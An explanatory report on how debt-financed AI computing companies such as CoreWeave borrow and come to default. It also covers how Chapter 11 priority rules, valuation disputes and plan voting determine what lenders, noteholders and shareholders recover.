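# Bankruptcy and recapitalisation of debt-financed AI computing companies: what creditors and shareholders recover

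## How AI computing companies borrow, and how they come to default

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out computing capacity on GPUs, the specialised processors, mostly made by Nvidia, that developers use to train and run AI models. CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius are among the best known. Neoclouds buy their chips largely with borrowed money, so lenders, bondholders, suppliers, customers and shareholders could all lose money if rental income stops covering debt payments. In the United States, a company that cannot pay its debts usually either negotiates privately with its creditors or files under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets it keep operating while a court supervises the division of its value. Either route often ends in a recapitalisation, in which creditors give up part of what they are owed in exchange for shares in the company. By early December 2026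 no large neocloud had gone through Chapter 11, so estimates of what creditors would recover have to be based on the debts themselves, the law, and failures in neighbouring industries.

### The business

A neocloud often signs up a customer before it owns the machines. It borrows money to buy GPUs, leases a building with enough electrical power to run them, and rents out the capacity. Small users may pay by the hour. Large ones usually sign a take-or-pay contract, which requires them to pay for reserved capacity even if they don't use it. The company uses this income to pay for electricity, staff and the building, then interest, then principal. Shareholders keep what is left, including anything the chips earn after the loans are repaid.

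Customers rent from smaller AI computing companies, or neoclouds, mostly because these can supply computing sooner than Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell much the same service and borrow more cheaply. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a research newsletter that Greg Collins writes from company filings, reports that Amazon's cloud division approached the utility Entergy Mississippi for power in April 2023 and wanted it within about twenty months, when transformers took forty-eight months to arrive. A neocloud with a powered building can sell to buyers whose own buildings are unfinished. Neoclouds also give Nvidia another outlet for its chips, and Nvidia paid $2 billion for CoreWeave shares in January 2026.

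The returns so far are thin. In the second quarter of 2026, by the same newsletter's count, CoreWeave took in $2,575 million and lost $49 million on operations before paying $640 million of interest. By the same count, Amazon's cloud segment earned 39.3 cents of operating profit on each dollar of sales that quarter, and Google's earned 35.5. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports operating income of $207 million on revenue of $3.66 billion for the next quarter. But interest had reached $846 million, about four times the operating income, and the company lost $709 million.

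Some of that gap comes with growth, since a neocloud borrows for equipment months before the equipment earns anything, but the gap means the company cannot stop raising money. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres out of operating cash, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), whereas a neocloud needs outside money. CoreWeave's spending exceeded its operating cash by $7.5 billion in the third quarter alone.

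### The layers of claims

A company's capital structure is all the claims on it, from the first in line for payment to the last. Debt is a promise to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. Equity is ownership. Shareholders have no right to any particular payment and receive whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Debt may be secured or unsecured. A secured lender can claim specific assets the borrower has pledged if the borrower does not pay, while an unsecured lender has only the borrower's general promise.

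Lenders charge higher rates on riskier loans. A chip-backed loan often carries a floating rate, which is a benchmark plus a margin. For dollar loans the benchmark is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which tracks the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury securities. Lenders quote margins in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so "SOFR plus 225" means 2.25 percentage points above SOFR. Every 100 basis points on a $1 billion loan costs the borrower $10 million a year. CoreWeave's margins range from 225 basis points on its safest loan to 1,300 on the riskiest part of an older one.

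CoreWeave's debt is the best documented in the industry and contains every common type.

CoreWeave's chip-backed loans are mostly delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), which the borrower draws in stages as equipment arrives. The borrower is generally a special-purpose subsidiary, a separate company that owns one group of assets and owes the debt that paid for them. On the loan called DDTL 4.0, lenders have a first claim on substantially all of the subsidiary's assets and on the shares in it, according to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 31 March. These loans began as private arrangements among a few lenders. The $3.1 billion DDTL 5.0 of May 2026 was the first publicly syndicated loan of this kind that investors could buy and trade in pieces, according to *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), published by the company's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. A neocloud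 in trouble may therefore have to negotiate with funds that it never borrowed from.

In vendor financing, the maker of the servers delivers them and lets the neocloud pay over several years. Most of CoreWeave's vendor financing is with recourse, meaning that the maker can claim against the parent company, not just the equipment.

A revolving credit facility lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. CoreWeave has pledged certain assets to secure its facility.

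Senior notes are bonds that pay a fixed rate of interest and return the principal in one sum at the end. CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of them in April 2026 at 9.75%, due in 2031 (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). "Senior" means that the holders rank ahead of any debt that has agreed to wait behind them, but these notes are unsecured, so a lender with a pledge over the chips is paid first from the value of the chips.

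Convertible notes are bonds that the holder may exchange for shares at a set price. Buyers accept a much lower interest rate in return for that option, about 2% on CoreWeave's convertibles due in 2031. If the shares do well, holders convert and the company doesn't have to repay the debt in cash. If the shares do badly, holders keep their bonds and want to be repaid in cash when the company is least able to find it.

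*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) is the most detailed source for the amounts at 30 September 2026. It lists the debt loan by loan, based on the company's third-quarter report. The figure for notes is the $6.3 billion of senior and convertible notes outstanding at the end of 2025, from CoreWeave's filing, plus the $14.5 billion that Cape Fear counts as added in the following nine months. The interest column shows the effective rates that CoreWeave reported in March.

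| Layer | What the lender can claim | Owed at 30 September 2026 | Effective interest, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three older chip-backed loans (DDTL 1.0, 2.0, 2.1) | GPUs, customer contracts and their cash | $6,429 million | 9% to 15% |
| Four newer chip-backed loans (DDTL 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 5.5) | GPUs, customer contracts and their cash | $11,210 million | 7% to 9% on the two then drawn |
| Vendor financing with recourse | The parent's promise, besides any claim on the equipment | $6,891 million | 10% |
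| Revolving credit facility | Certain pledged assets | $1,200 million | 6% |
| Senior and convertible notes | The parent's general promise | about $20,800 million | 10% senior, 2% convertible |
| Shares | Whatever remains | no fixed sum | none |

The rows add up to about $46.6 billion, close to the $46.9 billion that Dina took from the balance sheet; the table leaves out some small loans. The largest chip-backed loan was DDTL 4.0, at $4.583 billion, and the smallest was DDTL 1.0, at $1.139 billion. Unsecured notes made up nearly 45% of the total, up from less than a third at the end of 2025, when the total debt was less than half as large.

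When debt falls due matters as much as how much is owed. Cape Fear found that CoreWeave had $10,974 million of principal due in 2027, up from the $6,184 million reported three months earlier. Interest at the third quarter's pace would add about $3.4 billion, bringing the year's total to around $14.4 billion. By comparison, CoreWeave forecast revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026.

The comparison is harsher than CoreWeave's real position, because revenue was growing quickly and customers had contracted to buy $132.5 billion of future services. CoreWeave also told analysts to expect about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Prepayments help it meet its 2027 repayments, but they reduce what those customers will pay later, and the customers are creditors until they receive the computing time they have paid for. Not all of the 2027 principal is directly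 backed by customer contracts. Cape Fear estimates that 43% to 62% of it falls outside the chip-backed loans. Most of that portion is probably owed to equipment suppliers, because CoreWeave's March filing lists no senior or convertible notes due before 2030 apart from a small issue that it has since settled in shares.

### The routes to default

A company defaults when it breaches the terms of its debt. Default does not always lead to bankruptcy, but it gives creditors the right to demand immediate repayment of the full amount, which is called acceleration.

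Take a small neocloud that borrows $100 million to buy GPUs and repays over five years at 10%, in equal yearly payments of interest and principal together. The yearly payment is

100 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $26.4 million.

Suppose the company rents out the GPUs for $40 million a year and spends $10 million on power, staff and the building. That leaves $30 million, which is $3.6 million more than the $26.4 million it owes lenders that year. If revenue falls by 15%, to $34 million, running costs hardly change, because the company still has the building and most of the staff. It then has about $24 million with which to pay the $26.4 million. A fall in revenue of only about 9% would use up the $3.6 million margin. Rental prices for a given chip can fall that far when a newer one arrives, so lenders prefer customers who have agreed a price for years ahead.

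The simplest form of default is a missed payment. Bond terms usually allow a grace period, often thirty days for interest, and a company that plans to restructure may use it to negotiate while it still has its cash.

A company can also default while paying every instalment on time, by breaking a covenant, which is a promise in the loan agreement about how it will run its business. Many lenders require income to exceed debt payments by some ratio. The neocloud in the example starts at 30 / 26.4, or 1.14. If its lenders insist on 1.10, a 2.5% fall in revenue puts it in breach, long before it runs short of cash. Lenders want this early warning so that they can negotiate with the borrower while there is still value to save. Other covenants limit the borrower's freedom to take on more debt, pay dividends or sell assets. The subsidiary that owes DDTL 4.0 is subject to all three limits, and must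 also hold enough cash for roughly the next three months of interest, principal and operating expenses. An event of default obliges it to repay early. Lenders often waive a breach in return for a fee, a higher margin or more collateral.

A company that has met every payment so far can still default if it cannot refinance. Suppose the $100 million is a bond, with $10 million of interest due each year and all the principal due at the end of the fifth. Even after the 15% fall in revenue, the company has $14 million a year left after interest, or $70 million over five years. It must borrow the other $30 million against five-year-old chips. At the original revenue it would have saved exactly $100 million, but only if it had spent none of it on growth, whereas all neoclouds spend some.

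CoreWeave has this exposure on a large scale, with $14.6 billion of its debt maturing in 2031 and 2032 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *What the Price Believes*). Its ability to refinance that debt will depend on the market as well as on the company, and the market can turn quickly. In the spring of 2026 investors bought $500 million more of CoreWeave's notes than it had first offered. By October they doubted that it could sell any more (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*), and in November the company told analysts that it did not intend to issue unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. It could still borrow against customer contracts, at an expected yield of 7% to 7.5%.

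A growing neocloud may need more money well before any of its debt matures. At the end of March, CoreWeave had $9.6 billion of construction in progress, nearly a quarter of the original cost of its property and equipment, and none of this construction was bringing in revenue yet. If funding stops when a site is half built, the company owes the debt on the equipment already delivered but has no customer income from the site to pay it.

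Under a cross-default clause, a breach of one debt above a certain size counts as a breach of another, even if the company has met all its obligations to the second lender. A milder version, cross-acceleration, takes effect only when the first lender demands repayment. Lenders ask for these clauses so that they don't have to wait while another lender collects the cash. Each clause is reasonable on its own, but together they can turn a dispute over one loan into a demand for the entire debt, which no neocloud could meet. Guarantees have a similar effect. CoreWeave's parent company guarantees most of its subsidiaries' loans, so a failed deal in a subsidiary could become a claim on the parent, which owes the notes.

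### Running out of cash and owing more than the assets are worth

A company can fail because it lacks the cash to pay a bill due today, however much its assets might sell for next year. It can also fail because its assets are worth less than its debts, even if it is paying every bill. The Bankruptcy Code uses this second test to define insolvency for most companies. A company can file for Chapter 11 without meeting that definition, and it is usually a shortage of cash that forces it to file.

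The small neocloud can owe more than its chips are worth without defaulting. After one year it has paid $26.4 million, including $10 million in interest, and still owes $83.6 million. If a new generation of chips has meanwhile cut the market value of its GPUs from $100 million to $60 million, it owes $23.6 million more than they are worth. It can still make its loan payments as long as its customer keeps paying $40 million a year under contract. If the customer leaves, the lenders have to rely mainly on the resale value of the chips to get their money back.

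CoreWeave lost $740 million in the first quarter of 2026, but its operations brought in almost $3 billion of cash. Depreciation of $1.1 billion added to the loss but used no cash that quarter. Customers also paid over $1 billion of old invoices and $575 million in advance for future services, while suppliers were still waiting for nearly $1 billion. A loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a neocloud can pay its bills next month. The cash figure can also mislead, because the company can collect an old invoice only once and suppliers will not wait indefinitely.

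At the end of March CoreWeave had $55.6 billion of assets and $50.8 billion of liabilities, leaving $4.8 billion of equity. Its property and equipment stood at $36.4 billion after depreciation, and a further fall of about 13% in their value would have wiped out the equity. By the end of June property and equipment had grown to $46.7 billion, mostly GPUs. Fortune (2026) reported that some investors stayed away partly because they worried about how long the older chips would hold their value.

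Investors valued CoreWeave's equity above its book value. It was worth about $33 billion, based on the $61.39 share price that Cape Fear used in October and the number of shares outstanding in April. That price reflected contracts and future business that barely appear on a balance sheet. Cape Fear describes the shares as a call on the fleet's "second life", meaning what the GPUs will earn after their first contracts end. If that is right, lenders need the first contract to run its course, while shareholders also need a good second one.

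### Long leases and shorter contracts

An AI computing company's data-centre leases outlast both its chips and its customer contracts. Landlords who build data centres want tenants for about fifteen years, while customers for AI computing sign for a few years or less. At the end of March, CoreWeave's data-centre leases had initial terms of five to fifteen years, and its operating leases had eleven years left on average. It had also signed leases worth an estimated $40.7 billion that had not yet begun, plus a separate sixteen-year lease on a single site for $18.7 billion to $19.6 billion. Including the $17 billion it still owed on operating leases already running, its future rents came to more than $76 billion. Its $46.9 billion of debt does not include rent, but a company that stops paying rent loses the building where its chips generate revenue.

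Sceptics compare this with WeWork, which leased office buildings for up to fifteen years and sold desks by the month or the year. When the pandemic emptied the offices, WeWork's customers could leave but the company was still bound by its leases, and it filed for Chapter 11 in November 2023. In November 2025, when CoreWeave had $34 billion of leases that had not yet started, Fortune (2025) reported that bearish analysts thought the company might be overwhelmed by commitments so large relative to its revenue and cash flow. A neocloud is in one respect worse placed than WeWork was, because it owes money for equipment as well as rent, and that equipment may lose value much faster than office furniture.

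Operators reply that their customers are committed for longer than people who rent desks. CoreWeave's chip-backed loans rest on contracts with companies, reported to include Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, that have reserved capacity for years and must pay whether or not they use it. The early loans were designed so that the contracts lasted at least as long as the debt. If everything goes to plan, the customers' payments will have paid off the loan by the time the contracts end, and CoreWeave will own its GPUs outright.

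This is a good answer on the chip-backed loans but a weaker one on rent. Suppose the small neocloud has a fifteen-year lease on its building, and rent makes up $4 million of its $10 million annual running costs. Its loan and its customer's contract both end after five years, leaving it with old GPUs, no debt and $40 million of rent to pay over the next ten years. If powered buildings are still scarce, the lease may well be its most valuable asset, since it can install new chips there or pass the space on at a profit. If the shortage has ended, it is in WeWork's position. The sceptics and the operators therefore disagree largely about the price of powered space in the early 2030s, and nobody has good evidence on that.

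Contracts are also becoming less closely matched to loans. CoreWeave presented its $2.6 billion DDTL 5.5 as a way to finance shorter contracts, unlike earlier loans whose contracts ran until the debt matured. The company wants shorter contracts because more customers can sign them and they earn higher margins. But the lenders now depend on CoreWeave finding a new customer for the same GPUs before the loan is repaid, which is close to what the sceptics had said about the leases.

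Even under a long contract, a rich customer owes money only for computing that the neocloud delivers. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) documents this condition in CoreWeave's filed contracts. A rich customer therefore makes non-payment by the customer less likely, but protects lenders much less if the neocloud itself breaks down. If CoreWeave could not pay for electricity, or lost a building to its landlord, the customer could have grounds to withhold payment, and the contracts behind the loans would lose value just when the lenders needed them most.

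## Who is paid first, and when bondholders become the owners

How much a creditor recovers from a failed company depends on where its claim ranks and what the company is worth. The law settles most of the ranking in advance, but the company's value is a forecast. Creditors often disagree about it, because a difference of a billion dollars or two can decide which of them ends up owning the business.

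### The order of payment

A secured creditor is paid first, but only from the assets the borrower pledged to it and only up to their value. If a lender is owed $4 billion and has a lien (a legal charge) on GPUs and customer contracts worth $3 billion, it has a secured claim for $3 billion and an unsecured claim, called a deficiency claim, for the other $1 billion. Section 1111(b) of the Bankruptcy Code generally gives the lender a deficiency claim against the bankrupt borrower even if the loan agreement limited the lender to its collateral.

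The costs of the bankruptcy itself come next. These include lawyers' and bankers' fees, electricity and supplies bought since the filing, and any debtor-in-possession (DIP) loan, which is new money lent to the company during its case. An unprotected DIP loan ranks behind existing liens, and few lenders will offer one on those terms. *The Changing Nature of Chapter 11* (Bharath, Panchapagesan and Werner, 2014) explains that a court may therefore give the DIP lender a lien on unpledged assets, or even a lien that ranks ahead of the older ones on the same collateral. With a lien of the second kind, the DIP lender collects from that collateral before the existing secured lenders do.

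Priority claims are unsecured debts that Congress ranked ahead of other unsecured debts. They include many taxes and, up to a cap, wages and benefits earned shortly before the filing. Section 1129 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* requires a plan to pay the costs of the case in cash on the day it takes effect, unless a creditor agrees to other terms. It gives the company up to five years from the start of the case to pay these taxes.

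The Bankruptcy Code gives priority to some customer deposits, but only those of individuals buying for household use. An AI developer that has prepaid a neocloud is therefore an ordinary unsecured creditor unless its contract gives it a lien. These claims could be very large at a company such as CoreWeave, whose customers prepay billions of dollars.

General unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims. They include noteholders, landlords, lenders with deficiency claims and suppliers who hold no lien. Any preferred shareholders come next, and common shareholders are last.

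### One company at three values

Bankruptcy lawyers call this calculation a waterfall because each layer of claims is paid in full before the next receives anything. A hypothetical neocloud has $0.5 billion of DIP borrowing and case costs, a $4 billion secured loan and $5 billion of unsecured notes, for total claims of $9.5 billion. For simplicity, the example assumes that a single company owes all of this, that the secured loan has a lien on all the company's assets, and that the DIP loan and case costs rank ahead of that lien.

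If V is the company's enterprise value in billions of dollars, meaning the worth of the whole business before anyone divides it, and V is at least 0.5, then:

- the secured lenders receive V − 0.5, up to a limit of 4;
- the noteholders receive V − 4.5, up to a limit of 5, or nothing if V is below 4.5;
- the shareholders receive V − 9.5, or nothing if V is below 9.5.

| Enterprise value | DIP loan and costs | Secured loan ($4 billion) | Unsecured notes ($5 billion) | Old shareholders |
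|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion (87.5%) | nothing | nothing |
| $6 billion | $0.5 billion | $4 billion (100%) | $1.5 billion (30%) | nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $4 billion (100%) | $5 billion (100%) | $0.5 billion |

If the company is worth $4 billion, the secured lenders become its owners. The company borrows $0.5 billion to pay off the DIP loan and the costs, and the lenders exchange their loan for all of its shares, which are worth $3.5 billion. The notes and the old shares are cancelled, and their holders get nothing.

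If the reorganised company is worth $6 billion, it can carry the secured loan and the costs as $4.5 billion of new debt. The noteholders exchange their notes for all the new shares, which are worth the remaining $1.5 billion. They take shares because the bankrupt company does not have $1.5 billion in cash. The reorganisation also reduces annual interest, at a rate of 10%, from $900 million on the old loan and notes to $450 million on the new debt. The court must still find that the company is unlikely to need a second reorganisation. If $4.5 billion looks like too much debt, the secured lenders may have to accept some of the shares in place of part of their loan.

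At $10 billion every creditor can recover in full and the old shareholders keep something.

The fulcrum security is the most senior class of debt that the company's value cannot repay in full. In this company it is the secured loan if the company is worth between $0.5 billion and $4.5 billion, and the notes if it is worth between $4.5 billion and $9.5 billion. Investors who want to own a distressed company buy the debt they expect to be the fulcrum, since its holders usually receive the new shares. Unsecured bondholders often hold the fulcrum, as WorldCom's did in 2004, but senior lenders can too. Nine Energy Service, an oil-field supplier, filed for Chapter 11 in February 2026 with a deal to turn all $320 million of its first-lien notes into shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oil Field Vendor Nine Files Bankruptcy to Cut $320 Million Debt* (2026).

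The noteholders recover more, and the lenders less, if the lenders' lien covers only some of the company's assets. Suppose the $6 billion company has pledged only $3 billion of its assets, and the DIP loan and costs are paid from the rest. The lenders collect $3 billion from their collateral and have an unsecured deficiency claim for the remaining $1 billion they are owed. After the $0.5 billion of costs, $2.5 billion remains for $6 billion of unsecured claims, or 41.7 cents on the dollar. The noteholders' recovery rises from 30% to 41.7%, and the lenders' falls from 100% to 85.4%.

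Noteholders therefore search for assets that the lenders forgot to pledge or failed to register properly. They also dispute who owns the extra value that a working business has over its separate parts. Conference slides by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2023) describe an argument by the scholars Melissa Jacoby and Edward Janger for two waterfalls, one for the pledged assets and another for everything else, including the value of the company as a going concern. Secured lenders typically reply that their lien covers that value too. For a neocloud, the disputed value could be billions of dollars. GPUs that are installed, powered and earning rent are worth more than the same GPUs on a loading dock, partly because of the building, the staff and the software.

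### How a plan passes

The waterfall describes what creditors can insist on, but what they receive depends on a reorganisation plan, which the company usually proposes and the creditors vote on in classes. A class accepts the plan if more than half of the creditors voting, holding at least two-thirds of the dollar amount voted, vote for it. Any group with a little over a third of the notes in the example, or about $1.7 billion at face value, could therefore stop the noteholders' class from accepting. If the notes trade at 30 cents on the dollar, a fund could buy enough to do this for about $500 million. A class that receives nothing counts as rejecting the plan, and a class whose rights the plan leaves unchanged counts as accepting it.

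How a plan groups creditors into classes can decide the vote on it. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, a class may contain only substantially similar claims, and each must get the same treatment unless its holder agrees to less. But similar claims do not always have to go into one class. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bank of America National Trust and Savings Association v. 203 North LaSalle* (1999) concerned a partnership that owned 15 floors of a Chicago office building. Its bank had an unsecured deficiency claim of $38.5 million, and outside suppliers had unsecured claims of $90,000. The plan put them in separate classes and promised the suppliers full payment without interest. The suppliers voted for the plan, but the bank would have outvoted them in a single class.

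Their vote mattered because a court can confirm a plan that some classes reject, which is called cramdown. At least one class whose rights the plan alters (an impaired class) must have accepted it, not counting votes by company insiders. The plan must also not discriminate unfairly between classes of equal rank, and it must be "fair and equitable" to every class that rejected it.

For unsecured creditors, "fair and equitable" mainly means the absolute priority rule in section 1129(b). A plan can override a dissenting class of unsecured creditors only if the class receives the full value of its claims, or if nobody ranking below it receives or keeps anything on account of a junior claim or share. The rule predates the Code. In *Northern Pacific v. Boyd*, a 1913 railroad case, the Supreme Court held that stockholders could keep nothing until the creditors had been paid. Insiders had been using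 friendly reorganisations to keep their companies while creditors ranking between them and the senior lenders lost out.

The rule also limits senior creditors. According to the legislative notes printed with the U.S. Code, a dissenting class is entitled to assurance that no class above it receives more than 100% of its claims. The notes also allow a senior class to give up some of its recovery to a junior one, but only if every dissenting class in between is paid in full.

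An individual creditor who votes no has less protection than a class that does. The best-interests test guarantees each dissenter at least what it would have received if the company had been liquidated under Chapter 7, the part of the Code for closing a business and selling its assets. In the example, suppose a liquidation would raise $3 billion. Costs and the secured loan would absorb all of it, so the noteholders' guaranteed minimum is zero. If two-thirds of the noteholders accept a 20% recovery in shares when the company could support 30%, the others have to take 20% too. The faster a neocloud's assets would lose value in a shutdown, the less this test protects its bondholders.

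A plan can also override secured lenders by leaving their lien in place and repaying them over time, as long as the payments are worth at least as much today as the collateral. The notes to the U.S. Code give the example of a $15 million loan on property whose value has fallen from $18 million to $12 million. Ordinarily the lender would have a $12 million secured claim and a $3 million unsecured one. It may instead choose to have the whole $15 million treated as secured. It then gives up the unsecured claim, and the payments must total at least $15 million and be worth at least $12 million today.

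The choice gains the lender less than it appears to. Payments on $12 million over seven years at 8% total about $16.1 million, so a schedule that satisfies the $12 million test already meets the $15 million one. The benefit is the larger lien, which helps the lender if the collateral regains value and the company sells it or defaults again. That may be worth having on a building, but GPUs seldom regain their value, so a lender secured on them would probably do better to keep the unsecured claim.

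### Why creditors disagree about value

Every creditor knows the waterfall, so each argues for the value that suits its own layer.

Suppose the neocloud in the example is worth $6 billion, but the secured lenders persuade the court that it is worth $4.5 billion. The lenders are then the fulcrum and take all the shares in a company that owes only the $0.5 billion it borrowed to pay the costs. At the court's valuation, the shares are worth $4 billion, exactly what the lenders are owed. The shares are really worth $5.5 billion, so the lenders recover 137.5%. The extra $1.5 billion should have gone to the noteholders, who would have recovered 30%.

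Suppose the company is worth $4 billion, but the noteholders persuade the court that it is worth $6 billion. The lenders get $4 billion of new debt, which ranks behind $0.5 billion borrowed to cover the costs. That is more debt than the company can support. The noteholders get all the shares, so they gain most of the increase if business improves, while the lenders bear the loss if it doesn't. Shareholders want an even higher valuation, since they receive nothing unless it exceeds $9.5 billion.

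Experts usually estimate a company's value by multiplying forecast yearly earnings by a number taken from comparable companies, or by discounting future cash flows. With earnings of $1 billion, the lenders would get the company at a multiple of 4.5, and the noteholders would get it at a multiple of 6. Estimates for neoclouds can differ unusually widely, because much of their value depends on what their GPUs will earn as they age and on the future price of powered buildings. The lenders' expert can assume that five-year-old chips earn almost nothing, the noteholders' expert can assume that they earn well for years, and there is little history to test either assumption. Bankruptcy courts do rule on such questions. In October 2024, one held that Global Fertility & Genetics' plan was fair and equitable because the company's equity had no value when the business was considered on its own, according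 to a case summary from ABI.

Creditors also disagree about how long the bankruptcy should last. A secured lender whose collateral is worth more than its claim earns interest during the bankruptcy, while interest on unsecured notes generally stops on the day of the filing. In the $6 billion case, a year of interest at 9% on the secured loan would come to $360 million. That would reduce what the noteholders receive by the same amount, and their recovery would fall from 30% to about 23%.

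Yet well-covered lenders usually prefer a quick sale, even at a poor price. They recover everything at $6 billion and would get no more at $8 billion, but they would lose money at $4 billion. The noteholders keep most of any increase, so they would rather wait. Ayotte and Morrison (2009), in *Creditor Control and Conflict in Chapter 11*, found this pattern among 153 large companies that filed in the second half of 2001. Sales were significantly more likely when the secured lenders' claims were smaller than the company's assets. They were much less likely when those claims exceeded the assets, or when the company had no secured debt and the unsecured creditors stood to gain or lose the most. The evidence is statistical and covers only six months of filings, but it fits these incentives well.

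### How old shareholders still get something

At most values in the example the old shareholders are entitled to nothing. They can still come away with something in several ways.

The simplest way for shareholders to recover something is for creditors to agree to it. Absolute priority protects only a class that rejects the plan, so the rule does not apply if the noteholders accept a plan that gives shareholders 2% of the new company. Creditors may prefer this to a long dispute. Shareholders can contest the valuation, ask the court to appoint a committee to represent them, and appeal. The company's managers, who may own shares themselves, have the sole right to propose a plan for the first 120 days, and courts often extend that period. If a year of delay costs the noteholders $360 million in interest alone, paying shareholders $50 million to settle makes sense.

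In the 2002 reorganisation of the banana company Chiquita, creditors and preferred shareholders with claims of $1,002.6 million received new debt, cash, shares and warrants worth $836.5 million. They were $166 million short, but the old common shareholders still received $17.1 million, which Bharath and colleagues calculate was 2% of everything the plan distributed.

Shareholders often receive warrants in settlements, which are rights to buy new shares later at a fixed price. Warrants are useful when creditors and shareholders disagree about the company's value. In the $6 billion case, the old shareholders might receive warrants to buy 10% of the company at a price that values all its shares at $5 billion, the point at which the noteholders would have recovered in full. If the company's enterprise value rises to $12.5 billion and it still has $4.5 billion of debt, its shares are worth $8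 billion and the warrants about $300 million. If the creditors' lower forecast proves right, the warrants expire at no cost to the creditors. But because warrants are property, a class of unpaid creditors that rejects the plan can block them.

Old owners may also offer new money for a stake in the reorganised company. In a 1939 opinion, the Supreme Court suggested that stockholders could take part in a reorganisation if they contributed new money or its equivalent, reasonably matching what they received. In 1988 the Court held that a promise of future work and expertise did not qualify.

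The partners in *LaSalle* tried this route. They wanted to keep the Chicago building largely because losing it would have cost them about $20 million in taxes. Their plan offered $6.125 million over five years, worth about $4.1 million at the time, for full ownership of the reorganised partnership. The bank would have recovered an estimated 16% of its $38.5 million deficiency claim. Only the old partners could put in money, and nobody else had been allowed to propose a plan.

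The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the plan. The Court reasoned that an exclusive chance to buy the company was property, and that the partners had received it because they were the old owners. If they were offering the best available price, they did not need exclusivity; otherwise, they were getting a bargain at the bank's expense. A judge's opinion that the price was fair was not enough, because "the best way to determine value is exposure to a market." The Court left open whether the Code allows a new-money exception at all, and whether a market test requires rival plans or only rival bids. An existing shareholder who wants to put money into a bankrupt neocloud, such as a founder or an investor like Nvidia, will probably have to compete for the shares if a class of unpaid creditors objects.

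Shareholders are entitled to a recovery without anyone's consent only when the company is worth more than its debts. This is rare, but Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company that also hosted other companies' machines, left its old shareholders with part of the business in January 2024. The $10 billion row of the table overstates what shareholders would receive because it leaves out interest for the time spent in bankruptcy, which unsecured creditors of a solvent company can generally claim before shareholders receive anything. One year's interest at 10% on $5 billion of notes is $500 million, which would take everything the shareholders had left, even before counting the secured lenders' $360 million of interest. Hertz, the car-rental company, gave its old shareholders more than $1 billion when it left Chapter 11 in 2021. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that it also owed its noteholders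 interest at the full contract rate.

### How often shareholders are paid ahead of creditors

In the 1980s, shareholders usually received something even when creditors were not paid in full. Four studies of companies that filed for bankruptcy before 1990 found such departures from absolute priority in 72% to 78% of cases, and shareholders received on average 7.6% of the reorganised company's value.

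Bharath and colleagues tested whether this had lasted. They combined the 95 cases in the earlier literature with 531 large public companies that filed between 1991 and 2005, leaving out financial and real-estate companies. They compared what shareholders received, at market prices soon after the bankruptcy, with what strict priority would have given them.

Shareholders received more than they were entitled to in 117 of the 531 later cases (22%), and in 9% of cases from 2000 to 2005. The average amount also fell, to 0.44% of the reorganised company's value. Part of the decline came from companies being more deeply insolvent when they filed, which leaves shareholders with less to bargain over. But after adjustment for insolvency, size and other characteristics, the predicted chance of such a payment still fell from 59.5% in the 1980s to about 41% in the 1990s and 18% in the 2000s.

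One explanation is that creditors gained control of the process. Debtor-in-possession (DIP) lenders began to attach budgets, deadlines and other conditions to their loans. Creditors also agreed to bonuses for managers who finished the case quickly. Kmart sought a $4 million bonus for its new chief executive if its case ended by July 2003, with $7,299 deducted for each day after that. A departure from the priority order was 14.6% less likely when the company had a DIP loan and 10.1% less likely when it had a bonus plan.

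The link with DIP loans remained when the researchers allowed for lenders choosing companies where they expect to do well, which makes the explanation more convincing but doesn't prove it. Creditors have also been less able to use bonuses since the sample ended, because an April 2005 law sharply restricts bonuses for insiders in cases filed from mid-October 2005. Managers' personal interests mattered too. In the later cases, departures occurred 30% of the time when managers owned a significant stake and 19% when they did not. That difference is relevant to neoclouds whose founders still hold large stakes.

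Ayotte and Morrison reached a similar result from different data, which included private companies. Shareholders received a distribution ahead of unpaid creditors in at most 12% of their 2001 cases, and received nothing in at least 82%. *Emerging Patterns in Deviations from Absolute Priority Rules in Bankruptcy* (Carapeto, 2005) reports departures from absolute priority much more often, in at least two-thirds of cases, and shareholders benefited in most of those. Carapeto's count includes departures that favoured one group of creditors over another, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Even so, Carapeto found that the size of the departures had more than halved over 12 years, so all three studies show shareholders faring worse over time.

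None of this evidence is recent. *The Changing Face of Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (Hotchkiss, Thorburn and Wang, 2023) describes several changes since then in how creditors bargain, including more complicated debts and more plans agreed before the filing. Baird (2016), a bankruptcy scholar, argues that the main contest in large cases is now over who controls the company during bankruptcy, rather than over priority. The old studies are still the best available starting point for estimating what shareholders of a bankrupt neocloud would recover, which is probably nothing, with a small chance of a few percent.

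### Deals that skip a class

Creditors may agree to give up their own money, but they sometimes try to pass it to a friendly junior group, skipping a class that objects. A secured lender whose claim exceeds the company's whole value might call its payment to the old owners a gift from its own collateral. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected such a gift in the bankruptcy of DBSD North America, a satellite company. Its lenders had given shares and warrants to the old owner over the objection of Sprint, an unsecured creditor.

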